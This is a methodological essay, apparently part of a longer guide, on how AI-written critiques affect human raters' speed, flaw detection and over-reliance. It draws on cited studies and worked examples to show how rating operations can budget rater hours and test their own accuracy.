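Testing three time limits, each with and without critiques, requires six groups. By the earlier calculation, detecting a rise from 27% to 45% takes about 108 independent ratings per group, so detecting a rise of that size at every limit would take 648 ratings and at most 76 rater-hours. Smaller effects require far more ratings. Detecting the five-point difference at twelve minutes in the invented example would take about 500 per group, or up to 200 rater-hours for that limit alone. If the budget does not allow this, the operation can collect enough ratings at the limit closest to its normal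 working time and use the other limits only to look for large changes.

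## Checking whether faster rating misses flaws

Raters may finish sooner with critiques because the critiques save them work or because the raters have become less careful. Time per item falls in both cases, so to tell which has happened, an operation has to measure how many real flaws its raters find at a given speed and how many false ones they record.

### Moving along a curve or to a better one

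A speed-accuracy curve plots the detection rate against the minutes spent on an item. It rises quickly at first and then flattens. Raters who take less care move down the same curve, spending less time and finding fewer flaws. Useful critiques raise the curve, so raters can find more flaws in the same time or as many in less time.

The table continues the invented example from the discussion of time limits. Every summary has one planted flaw, and the critiques mention it 60% of the time.

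| Rater | Minutes | Planted flaw found |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted, usual pace | 8 | 70% |
| Unassisted, hurried | 6 | 55% |
| Assisted, checks the critiques and keeps searching | 6 | 73% |
| Assisted, checks the critiques and stops | 4 | 60% |
| Assisted, accepts every critique without opening the source | 1 | 60% |

Suppose the average rating time falls from eight minutes to six, and that raters who simply hurry find 55% of the flaws while raters who make good use of critiques find 73%. The time logs would show the same 25% saving for both groups.

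With critiques, the rater who stops after four minutes finds more flaws than an unassisted rater would in the same time, which is 33%. But the rating operation used to find 70% of the flaws, so it now misses more of them even though the critiques help.

In the last row, the rater checks nothing and still finds 60% of the planted flaws, in a quarter of the time the careful rater needs for the same result. This rater also records every false critique, so a detection rate is only meaningful alongside a count of false flaws.

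To measure how rating speed affects the detection of flaws, the experimenter has to vary the pace, for example by randomly assigning time limits. Comparing fast and slow raters within one condition is not enough, because the fast ones may be more skilled or have had easier items.

### Flaws the critiques leave out

The detection rate of assisted raters has two parts:

D = c·a + (1 − c)·u

Here c is the share of planted flaws that the critiques mention, a is how often raters accept those critiques, and u is how often raters find a flaw that no critique mentions.

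Suppose unassisted raters find 55% of the flaws. When given critiques that mention 60% of the flaws, they accept 95% of the valid critiques but find only 20% of the unmentioned flaws. Overall detection is 0.57 + 0.08, or 65%, a gain of ten points even though the raters search much less. If they then move to a new kind of text, where the critiques mention only 40% of the flaws, detection falls to 50%, which is worse than with no assistance.

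To measure u, the experimenter can plant a flaw and replace each critique that mentions it with one that doesn't. Unassisted raters judge the same items for comparison. Zouhar and colleagues did something similar by leaving inserted nonsense unmarked. Translators with AI marks found more of the nonsense than those without. But nonsense is easy to notice, so the test should also include subtle flaws.

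McAleese and colleagues produced such flaws for their 2024 work on code critics. Contractors inserted bugs into programs written by ChatGPT, then described each bug as if they had caught it in a review. They also had to confirm that an AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers did not enforce this rule strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably harder for both the critic and the researchers to find.

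The inserted bugs were more severe and harder for reviewers to catch than bugs that raters had noticed in ordinary ChatGPT answers. Neither kind represents all natural errors, since even the bugs from ordinary answers were only those that a person had noticed. Researchers can use inserted bugs to test whether critiques change how well raters search, but not to estimate what share of natural flaws raters find.

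For the bugs from ordinary answers, people preferred contractors' reviews written with the critic to those written without it in about 60% of comparisons. But the assisted reviews were no more comprehensive than the critic's own, so the contractors mainly helped by removing invented bugs and nitpicks. This suggests that they found few serious problems the critic had missed, although the researchers did not measure u directly.

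In a separate test, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two programs was correct, without running the code. Critiques did not help them significantly. McAleese and colleagues suspect the critic was too weak for the task. They sampled many solutions to find suitable pairs but generated only one critique for each program, and the critic often could not spot the bug. When c is close to zero, raters spend time on the critiques but gain almost nothing from them.

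Testing whether raters search less for flaws takes many ratings. By the formula given earlier, detecting a fall in u from 27% to 17% requires about 265 independent ratings per condition. If one item in twenty contains a suitable planted flaw, raters must rate 5,300 items per condition. Even with 265 test ratings per condition and identical results in both, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would extend more than seven percentage points on either side of zero.

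### Critiques accepted unchecked

Checking a critique costs the rater effort, and often the rater gains little from it. Let r be the share of critiques that are false, L the minutes a rater loses by accepting a false one, for instance by having to redo the item, and v the checking time. A rater who only wants to save time will check if

r·L > v

If a check takes 15 seconds and one critique in five is false, checking is worthwhile only if L is more than 75 seconds. If one in fifty is false, L must be more than 12.5 minutes. Raters therefore have less reason to check as the critic improves, and no reason if nobody notices their mistakes. Conscientious raters will check anyway, but an operation should not assume that all its raters will.

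The most direct test is to insert false critiques and compare how often raters accept valid and false ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines good use of AI advice as telling correct from incorrect advice and acting on the difference. A rater who accepts 90% of valid critiques and 20% of false ones does this fairly well, while one who accepts 90% and 85% hardly does it at all. The overall acceptance rate isn't enough to tell these raters apart, because a high rate may only mean that most critiques are valid.

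The inserted critiques should resemble the critic's usual mistakes and be about as rare. If half the critiques are suddenly false, raters will probably become more suspicious than they are in ordinary work. The operation also has to remove the test ratings from its data afterwards.

Logging how long raters take to accept each critique is an easier way to spot when they may be missing flaws. A 25-word critique takes about six seconds to read, so a rater who regularly accepts such critiques after two seconds is not checking them.

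A longer rating time is weak evidence of care. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people follow the AI more often, largely when its prediction was wrong. The most persuasive explanations also led to the slowest responses. People may have spent the extra time reading a convincing argument for a wrong answer.

In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who deliberated longer followed wrong AI advice less often, but also rejected correct advice more often. Participants with more at stake took longer, yet tended to defer more to the AI when it was wrong, though not to a statistically significant degree. The most useful graph therefore plots acceptance rate against rating time, with separate lines for valid and false critiques. If both lines fall as rating time increases, raters are becoming more sceptical of all critiques. If only the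 line for false critiques falls, raters are probably using the extra time for useful checks.

### Sound outputs marked down

A false critique can also lower the score of a flawless output. Tests with planted flaws don't detect this problem, because every output in them is flawed. In one sample published by McAleese and colleagues, the critic faulted a short encryption program for its choice of library and for not checking whether messages had been altered. At least one of these objections was invented, but a rater would need to know about encryption to tell which.

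To measure how false critiques affect scores, the experimenter can take outputs that careful readers have found sound and show raters a false critique in a randomly chosen half of the ratings. The comparison should include everyone who saw the false critique, whether or not they accepted it, because a rater may reject a critique and still give a slightly lower score due to the doubt it raised.

If false critiques lower scores by half a point on a seven-point scale, a system that receives more of them will look worse than an equally good competitor. Such errors can matter more than random ones when a developer trains on the ratings, because they consistently discourage the same kind of output. McAleese and colleagues warn that a critic might introduce new consistent biases while removing some human ones.

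### When longer checks only add confidence

Slower work does not necessarily catch more errors. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) had 106 freelancers answer 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. They then saw an answer from the language model GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right, and revised their estimate. Finally, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes without AI and gave a last estimate.

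Half of the participants also received research guidance from the same model, consisting of six questions intended to help them evaluate its answer. Participants with the guidance were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, which was not a significant difference. Those with the guidance did significantly worse in the first of two waves of recruits, but not in the second.

The model was right on 75% of the questions. Participants each spent around 16 hours on research and would have done about as well by accepting every answer. After the research, their confidence in the model's answer rose even when the answer was wrong, though by less than when it was right. Several wrote that they trusted the AI more because they had found nothing to contradict it.

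Poor guidance may have contributed. Specialists reviewed the twelve questions that the model had answered wrongly and judged only 39% of its suggested research questions likely to point a layperson towards the error. The task was also much harder than checking a critique against a linked sentence in a source passage, which a rater can often do quickly. The experiment is more relevant to critiques that require outside knowledge, where failing to find contrary evidence proves little.

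In a smaller preliminary experiment, 192 people discussed four questions each with a language model. They were right 69% of the time, significantly less than the model's 75%. Those who had first read the model's arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), the longer version of the paper, also reports that these arguments improved accuracy on questions where the model was wrong.

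Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the conversations from Bowman and colleagues' 2022 experiment, in which people working with a model did better than either did alone. On the exam questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they did not. They were most accurate when they sent none. The researchers suggest participants often answered by themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model.

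People can score much higher with a model's help without checking its reasoning, by answering the questions they know and copying the model on the rest. Suppose that people know 40% of the answers and guess the rest from four options, which makes them right 55% of the time on their own. The model is right 60% of the time, whether or not people know the answer. With this strategy, they reach 40% + 0.6 × 60%, or 76%. If the model is right 95% of the time, the same strategy reaches 97%, only two points more than the model alone. There is no gain over the model alone if the model correctly answers every question that people know.

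The reanalysis does not prove that participants used this strategy, because people may also ask more about questions they find hard. The pattern was absent in the task with long stories, where a five-minute limit kept participants from reading the whole text, so the strategy does not explain the large improvement on those stories. The reanalysis does suggest that some of the planted flaws in rating experiments should be ones that raters can't recognise from general knowledge, such as a changed date that can be caught only by checking the source. Raters who check only what already looks odd will miss these.

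### One suggestion or arguments on several

A more recent experiment, reported in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026), measured what people gain and lose when an AI gives them a single answer. Each of the 450 participants saw ten harmless posts and two illegal ones in an imitation social media feed. They had to report the illegal posts and choose the provision of German law that each one violated.

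One group worked without AI, another saw one suggested provision with a short explanation, and the third saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none preselected. In the two AI groups, the assistance was correct on one illegal post and deliberately misleading on the other.

| | Single suggestion | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
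| Correct when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

The suggestion saved about 32 seconds, or 14%, compared with the arguments. The difference was borderline significant (p = 0.064 in the main analysis and just under 0.05 in a one-sided test). The comparison covers only the two AI groups, so it does not show that either kind of assistance was faster than working alone. The 28-point difference in accuracy when the AI was wrong is far more certain.

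If these percentages held elsewhere, the single suggestion would produce more correct decisions only when the AI was right more than about 86% of the time. This threshold is rough, because the suggestion's 4.7-point advantage when the AI was right could be due to chance. In 2023, Si and colleagues found a similar trade-off with opposed explanations, but their explanations lowered accuracy much more when the single explanation would have been right.

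Participants were least accurate when the AI made a plausible error by favouring a provision closely related to the correct one, such as the provision on incitement to crime for a post that was hate speech. They more easily spotted the error when the provision had nothing to do with the post. A test with absurd false critiques would therefore make raters look more careful than they are. It is better to use critiques that get one detail wrong, such as naming the wrong person for the right event.

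The arguments did not improve participants' written reasons, which were about equally good in all three groups. The study also provides little information on false alarms, because the researchers excluded some participants for reporting harmless posts. A team worried about unfairly low scores needs to run its own test with outputs that have no flaws.

### AI advice under time pressure

People who have to work quickly may rely on the AI more, but the evidence is mixed. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) found that people under time pressure were quicker when they saw the AI's advice before making their own decision than with other kinds of assistance, but they also followed wrong advice more often. This difference did not appear without time pressure. People who over-relied more were also quicker on average, so rewarding the fastest raters may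 mean rewarding those who check the AI's advice least.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate. In each round, the experts judged half of the images under a time limit. The AI was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial, realistic errors on the rest.

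Overall, the AI made experts more accurate and offset some of the harm from the time limit. But in about 7% of the assisted estimates, an expert moved from the correct side of an important medical threshold to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate. Under time pressure, these reversals were no more frequent, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth.

The researchers described each final estimate as a weighted average:

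F = (1 − ω)·I + ω·A

I is the expert's own estimate, A is the AI's, and ω is the weight the expert gives the AI's estimate. An expert who moves from 20% to 30% after seeing an AI estimate of 40% gives it a weight of 0.5. On average, the experts gave the AI's estimates nearly as much weight as their own earlier ones, and they gave them more weight when time was short. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

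The finding that time pressure did not make reversals more frequent is uncertain. If all 28 experts judged all 20 images, a 7% reversal rate means only about 39 reversals across both time conditions, too few to detect a moderate difference. The experts also all worked alone before using the AI, so the study can't fully separate the effect of the AI from that of practice.

Rosbach and colleagues cite some earlier studies that found more reliance under time pressure and others that found less. *Offloading Score* (2026), however, treats greater reliance under time pressure as robust enough to validate a new measure of reliance. In its study, 20 people had one hour for programming tasks and another 20 had four hours, and the one-hour group was expected to show more reliance. For raters, the safest approach is to insert false critiques at both the normal and the faster pace. If raters accept more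 of them at the faster pace, part of the time saving comes from less checking.

### Four reviewers with one critique

Raters who see the same critique may agree with each other without being more accurate. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (Wang, Spinde and colleagues, 2026) describes a small feasibility study in which four people read the same AI-written critique of a paper rejected by ICLR, a machine learning conference. They scored the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original four reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The researchers suggest that the detailed critique may have drawn the new scores towards the borderline.

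All four found the task easier than an ordinary review, and two never opened the paper. The study did not measure how long they took. Three thought the procedure improved the quality of their work, and one thought it lowered the quality.

A test with four people and one paper can show that the procedure is workable, but very little about its effects. If someone drew four scores at random, with replacement, from the original 3, 6, 6 and 8, all four would fall within one point of each other about 7% of the time. The critique was also not the only difference between the two groups. They consisted of different people, and the original scores date from after the authors had replied to the reviews. Nobody knows the paper's correct score, so the closer agreement could reflect better judgement or a shared mistake.

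A rating operation can test this with many more items, including outputs with planted flaws. Some pairs of raters would see the same critiques of an output, while in other pairs each rater would see separately generated critiques. If sharing critiques makes raters agree more but not find more of the flaws, the additional agreement comes from following the same critic.

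## Allocating a fixed budget of rater time to long outputs

A team with a fixed number of rating hours can rate more outputs, assign more raters to each output, or give each rater more time per output. The choice matters most for long outputs, because an expert may need hours to grade one.

### What expert grading costs

In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals from 44 occupations compared AI-made work products, such as spreadsheets and slide decks, with ones made by people. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Reviewing work on a task they had not graded before took professionals 109 minutes, while doing such a task took 404. The researchers collected nine comparisons per model for each of 220 tasks. At an hour each, that is about 2,000 expert hours per model, though graders who ranked several products together may have needed fewer.

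Review also cancels much of the time that AI saves. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in 2025, finished these tasks about 90 times as fast as a professional, in around 4.5 minutes. Graders preferred its work to the human version 39% of the time. If a professional reviews each AI product and redoes the other 61% of tasks, the expected time per task is

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

This is only 1.12 times as fast as working without AI. If critiques halved the review time without causing wrong decisions, it would be about 1.3 times as fast.

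Research replications take even longer to grade. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *PaperBench*, tested whether AI agents could reproduce the results of 20 machine learning papers, and found that grading a single attempt could take an expert tens of hours. Their rubrics contain an average of 416 pass-or-fail criteria per paper. They estimate that an expert who knows the paper can check each criterion in under 15 minutes. At 15 minutes each, a full grading would take 104 hours.

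Benchmarks from 2026 also required a lot of expert work. Graders in *Exposía* (2026) needed one to two hours to grade a student's research proposal. A full review with comments took two to four hours early in the semester and one to two hours once raters had experience. For *DRBench Pro* (2026), ten PhD-level annotators checked 12 AI-written research reports against lists averaging 308 required points per report. An AI judge evaluated reports for about $0.27 each. *ReportLogic* (2026) paid annotators about $28 for each pair of long reports they judged and used three annotators per pair.

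Experts can judge much faster when the question is simpler. In *Remote Labor Index* (2025), evaluators judged AI work from the perspective of a reasonable client. They had up to 20 minutes and took 11.4 on average. The researchers expect evaluators to agree less as AI work becomes more complex, and suggest using more experienced evaluators and giving them more time.

### When output grows faster than review

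If nobody plans how to divide reviewers' hours, reviewers will divide them themselves when work piles up. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, observed this at a mid-sized software company that set out to double its engineers' output with AI. They analysed 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues usually review before they are added to the product.

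By April 2026, the number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with written comments from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share that received automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

If these shares have the same baseline as the volume, the number of pull requests without any human review rose about ninefold. The number with human comments rose by about two thirds, only slightly more than the number of reviewers did. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. Each reviewer's capacity for careful review seems to have stayed about the same.

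The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is mildly reassuring. But He and colleagues point out that this measure misses undiscovered defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. The study did not plant flaws to test detection, so it can't show whether the automated reviewers made up for the lost human attention.

### The budget formula

The number of flaws that raters find with a fixed budget is

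flaws found = (60B / t) · p · d

B is the number of rater hours, t is the minutes per item, p is the share of items with a flaw, and d is the detection rate. The formula assumes that each item has one rater and at most one flaw.

Suppose an operation has 100 hours and a large supply of summaries, all of them flawed. With the times and detection rates from OpenAI's 2022 summary project, the results would be:

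| | Minutes per item | Items rated | Detection rate | Flaws found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted | 6.27 | 957 | 27% | 258 |
| With eight critiques | 6.26 | 958 | 45% | 431 |

The times and detection rates come from two different experiments, so no group of raters achieved these totals. But assisted raters could spend up to 10.4 minutes per summary and still find at least as many flaws per hour as unassisted raters.

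If only one summary in ten had a flaw, both totals would fall by 90%, and raters with critiques would still find 67% more flaws. The number of invalid flaws would not fall in the same way, because raters can also record them on sound summaries. At the earlier rates of 0.23 invalid flaws per summary without critiques and 0.39 with them, spending five minutes of the 100 hours dismissing each one would reduce the totals in the table to about 218 and 329. The advantage of critiques would shrink from 67% to 51%.

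### Plentiful items and fixed batches

When there are more items than anyone can rate, critiques are useful if they raise d/t, the detection rate per minute. When every item in a batch needs a rating, the number of items fixes the minutes available for each, and the benefit of critiques depends on how many more flaws they help raters find in that time.

The table applies a budget of 100 rater hours to the invented example from the discussion of time limits, in which reading takes two minutes and checking the critiques takes another two.

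| Minutes per item | Items rated | Flaws found, unassisted | Flaws found, assisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,500 | 495 | 900 |
| 6 | 1,000 | 551 | 732 |
| 12 | 500 | 432 | 460 |
| 20 | 300 | 292 | 295 |

When items are plentiful, unassisted raters find the most flaws per minute if they spend about six minutes on each item. Assisted raters do so at four minutes, so they should check the critiques and move on. By then they have found an average of 0.15 flaws per minute, and another minute of searching the same summary would add only 0.07. A rater who wants to find as many flaws as possible should leave an item when they would find fewer flaws in the next minute there than in an average minute of work, including reading time.

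Critiques help most when a backlog leaves raters little time for each item. When raters have 12 minutes for each of 500 summaries, critiques help them find only 28 more flaws. When the same total time is spread over 1,500 summaries, critiques help them find 405 more.

Raters who move on after four minutes find none of the 600 flaws that the critiques leave out, and the total does not show this. If the critic regularly misses one serious kind of flaw, these raters will miss it too, so some raters should keep searching without critiques.

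### Sending only uncertain items to people

Letting an AI rater decide the items on which it is confident can also save hours of human rating. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, only 280 of 1,918 sentences (14.6%) went to people.

| Who rated the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone, majority vote | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with unassisted people on uncertain sentences | 89.3% |
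| AI, with evidence-assisted people on uncertain sentences | 91.3% |

At the speeds in the study, rating every sentence an average of 5.5 times would take about 420 hours. Rating only the 280 uncertain sentences that often would take about 100 hours, even at the slower pace of raters who saw evidence. Sending people only the uncertain sentences saves about three quarters of their time, and the result is more accurate than either people or the AI alone.

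Some of the two-point gain from evidence may be due to practice, because the assisted raters included people from the earlier experiments. The researchers also chose the confidence threshold using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy, so accuracy on new items will probably be somewhat lower.

The main risk is that nobody sees the AI's confident mistakes. Of the AI's roughly 236 errors, about 111 were in the uncertain sentences, leaving about 125 among the 1,638 sentences that people never checked. These make up about three quarters of the errors remaining in the best result. Even if people had judged all 280 uncertain sentences correctly, accuracy would have reached only 93.5%.

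Experts, or raters with much more time, should check a random sample of the items the AI is confident about, because ordinary raters may not be accurate enough. By the same arithmetic, the AI was wrong on about 8% of its confident sentences, while the majority vote of unassisted raters was wrong on about 18% of them, so most disagreements would be the raters' mistakes.

An AI rater can also be good at some questions and poor at others. *An Agentic Approach Towards Replication Package Quality Evaluation* (2026) tested an AI agent that checks the data and code researchers publish so that others can repeat their work. The agent agreed with human assessments on 84.6% of questions about code and software environment but only 38.0% of those about experimental rigor. With results like these, people should answer the rigor questions themselves and check only a sample of the agent's other answers.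 AI raters may need little help on narrower questions. The AI grader in *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) matched human labels on 96.86% of 732 rubric items.

AI graders may also replace the least expert raters. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) found that AI graders with a single rubric matched or beat nonexperts in several cases, at less than a thousandth of the cost. The human comparison was a small pilot, so a rating operation should repeat the comparison on its own items before moving money from nonexperts to experts.

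### Judging from summaries of the parts

Raters can save reading time by working from summaries of a long source. At OpenAI, Wu and colleagues (2021) let raters use chapter summaries to judge AI-written summaries of whole books. OpenAI later wrote that this made evaluation much easier.

Reading chapter summaries instead of the full text could save raters a lot of time. At 240 words a minute, a 100,000-word novel takes about seven hours to read. If it has 20 chapters, each with a 200-word summary, a rater can read all the summaries in about 17 minutes.

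But the rater can only catch errors that the chapter summaries reveal. Suppose a book summary says that a character died in a fire when she drowned. If the chapter summary mentions only that she died, the rater can't notice the error. If it also gives fire as the cause, the error looks confirmed, which is a particular danger when the same model writes both summaries. A true statement may also look invented because the chapter summary left out the event.

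If the chapter summaries preserve the evidence needed to detect a share s of the errors in a book summary, and raters catch a share d of those, then raters catch s·d of all the errors. With s at 70% and d at 80%, they catch 56%. To estimate s, the team running the evaluation can plant errors in book summaries and check whether the chapter summaries contain enough to expose them. The team should also have someone compare a random sample of chapter summaries with the text, and give raters links to the original chapters for statements they can't settle from the summaries.

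Dividing the judgement into separate criteria does not always help. Dev and colleagues found that AI graders consistently did worse with this approach than with simpler ones. Separate criteria make it easier for human raters to share the work, since each can take a few. But every rater then has to become familiar with the output, and they may all miss a problem that falls between two criteria.

### Rating part of each output

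A rater can also read only some pages of a report, but the choice of pages matters because the score for one part may not predict the score for the whole. *PaperBench* has a cheaper version that grades only whether the code looks right and skips the criteria about running it and matching the original paper's results. This cuts the cost of AI grading by about 85%, from $66 to $10 per attempt. But for the one model that Starace and colleagues report, scores on the two versions had a correlation of only 0.48, so the cheaper version's score explains about 23% of the variation in the full score.

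This is partly because the code criteria measure something different from the rest. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) makes a similar point about tests that score only a final answer and leave the rest of the work unchecked. If developers train a model on ratings of one fixed part, the model may also get worse at the unrated parts.

Choosing pages at random avoids this bias, but it still misses most isolated flaws. If a rater reads a share s of a report with m flaws in random places, the chance that at least one flaw falls in the sample is

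1 − (1 − s)^m

A random 20% sample of a report has a 20% chance of including a flaw if the report has one, and a 67% chance of including at least one if it has five. Random sampling is therefore a poor way to approve individual reports. It also misses omissions and contradictions between distant pages.

Sampling works much better for estimating how often a system makes mistakes. Raters with time to read 100 pages could read ten pages from each of ten reports or one page from each of 100. If a fifth of the variation in flaws per page comes from differences between reports, the earlier formula for repeated ratings gives a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. The 100 pages from ten reports are then only as informative as about 36 pages from separate reports. The advantage of sampling more reports shrinks if raters need a long time to understand each one before they can judge a page.

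### Dividing the hours

For finding flaws, rating a new item is usually a better use of time than having a second rater check the same one. If each rater independently finds a share d of an item's flaws, the second rater adds d·(1 − d). With d at 45%, the second rater finds about another 25% of the item's flaws, while a first rater on a new flawed item finds 45%.

When no new items are left, the choice is between a second rater and a longer rating. In the invented example, one assisted rater with 12 minutes finds 92% of the flaws. Two with six minutes each find only 82% between them, because both have to read the summary and check the same critiques. With real raters, however, the second may notice many things that the first would have missed even with more time, which favours using two. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, two human reviewers of the same paper made the same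 criticism of the same part only 3.4% of the time, compared with 20.9% for two AI reviewers.

Using several raters also makes each verdict more reliable. In the fact-checking study, majority votes raised accuracy from 75.1% to 80.6%, but collecting 5.5 ratings per sentence took about 13 minutes of rater time, compared with 2.4 minutes for one rating. How much extra raters help depends on how often raters disagree. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), experts ranked several attempts to reproduce the same result. The correlation between two experts' rankings was only 0.30, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse. The researchers had selected tasks on which two AI judges disagreed, so typical tasks may need fewer raters.

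An operation can divide its hours as follows.

1. Set aside perhaps a fifth of the hours for planted flaws, checks of items that only an AI has rated, and follow-up of invalid flaws. If these tasks have no hours of their own, raters will probably skip them when work piles up.

2. Run a pilot with and without critiques at two or three speeds, and record the detection rate and invalid flaws at each. Compare the AI rater with experts at different confidence levels and on different kinds of question.

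3. If the aim is to find as many flaws as possible and items are plentiful, use one rater per item at the speed with the highest d/t. If flaws differ in seriousness, weight them before calculating d.

4. If every item needs a verdict, divide the hours by the number of items. If that leaves too little time to read the output and check the critiques, let the AI decide the items on which the pilot found it reliable.

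5. If each verdict has to be reliable, start with two raters and call a third only when they disagree. For yes-or-no verdicts, this gives the same result as a majority of three. With the 94.4% agreement in the *Remote Labor Index*, it would take about 2.06 ratings per item instead of three, a saving of 31%.

6. If the aim is to compare systems by their average scores, choose the number of raters per item with

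   k = √[(c / r) · (σ² / τ²)]

Here c is the time in minutes needed to prepare an item, r is the minutes per rating, σ² is the variance between raters on the same item, and τ² is the variance in quality between items. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), clinicians spent an average of 17.7 minutes on each accepted rubric. If a rating then took five minutes and the two variances were equal, k would be about 1.9, so two raters per item would be best. If the items need no preparation, one rater per item is enough.

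Suppose an operation has 100 hours to judge 2,000 summaries. Dividing the hours equally leaves three minutes per summary, which is too short for raters to read it and check eight critiques. If the AI is confident about 1,600 of them, raters can spend 80 hours on the other 400, or 12 minutes each. Experts can use the remaining 20 hours to check 100 of the confident verdicts, chosen at random. If they find eight errors, the best estimate is 128 errors in all 1,600, with a 95% confidence interval from about 65 to 240. If even 65 errors would be too many, the operation should let the AI decide fewer summaries alone, and either find more hours or spend less time on each rating.
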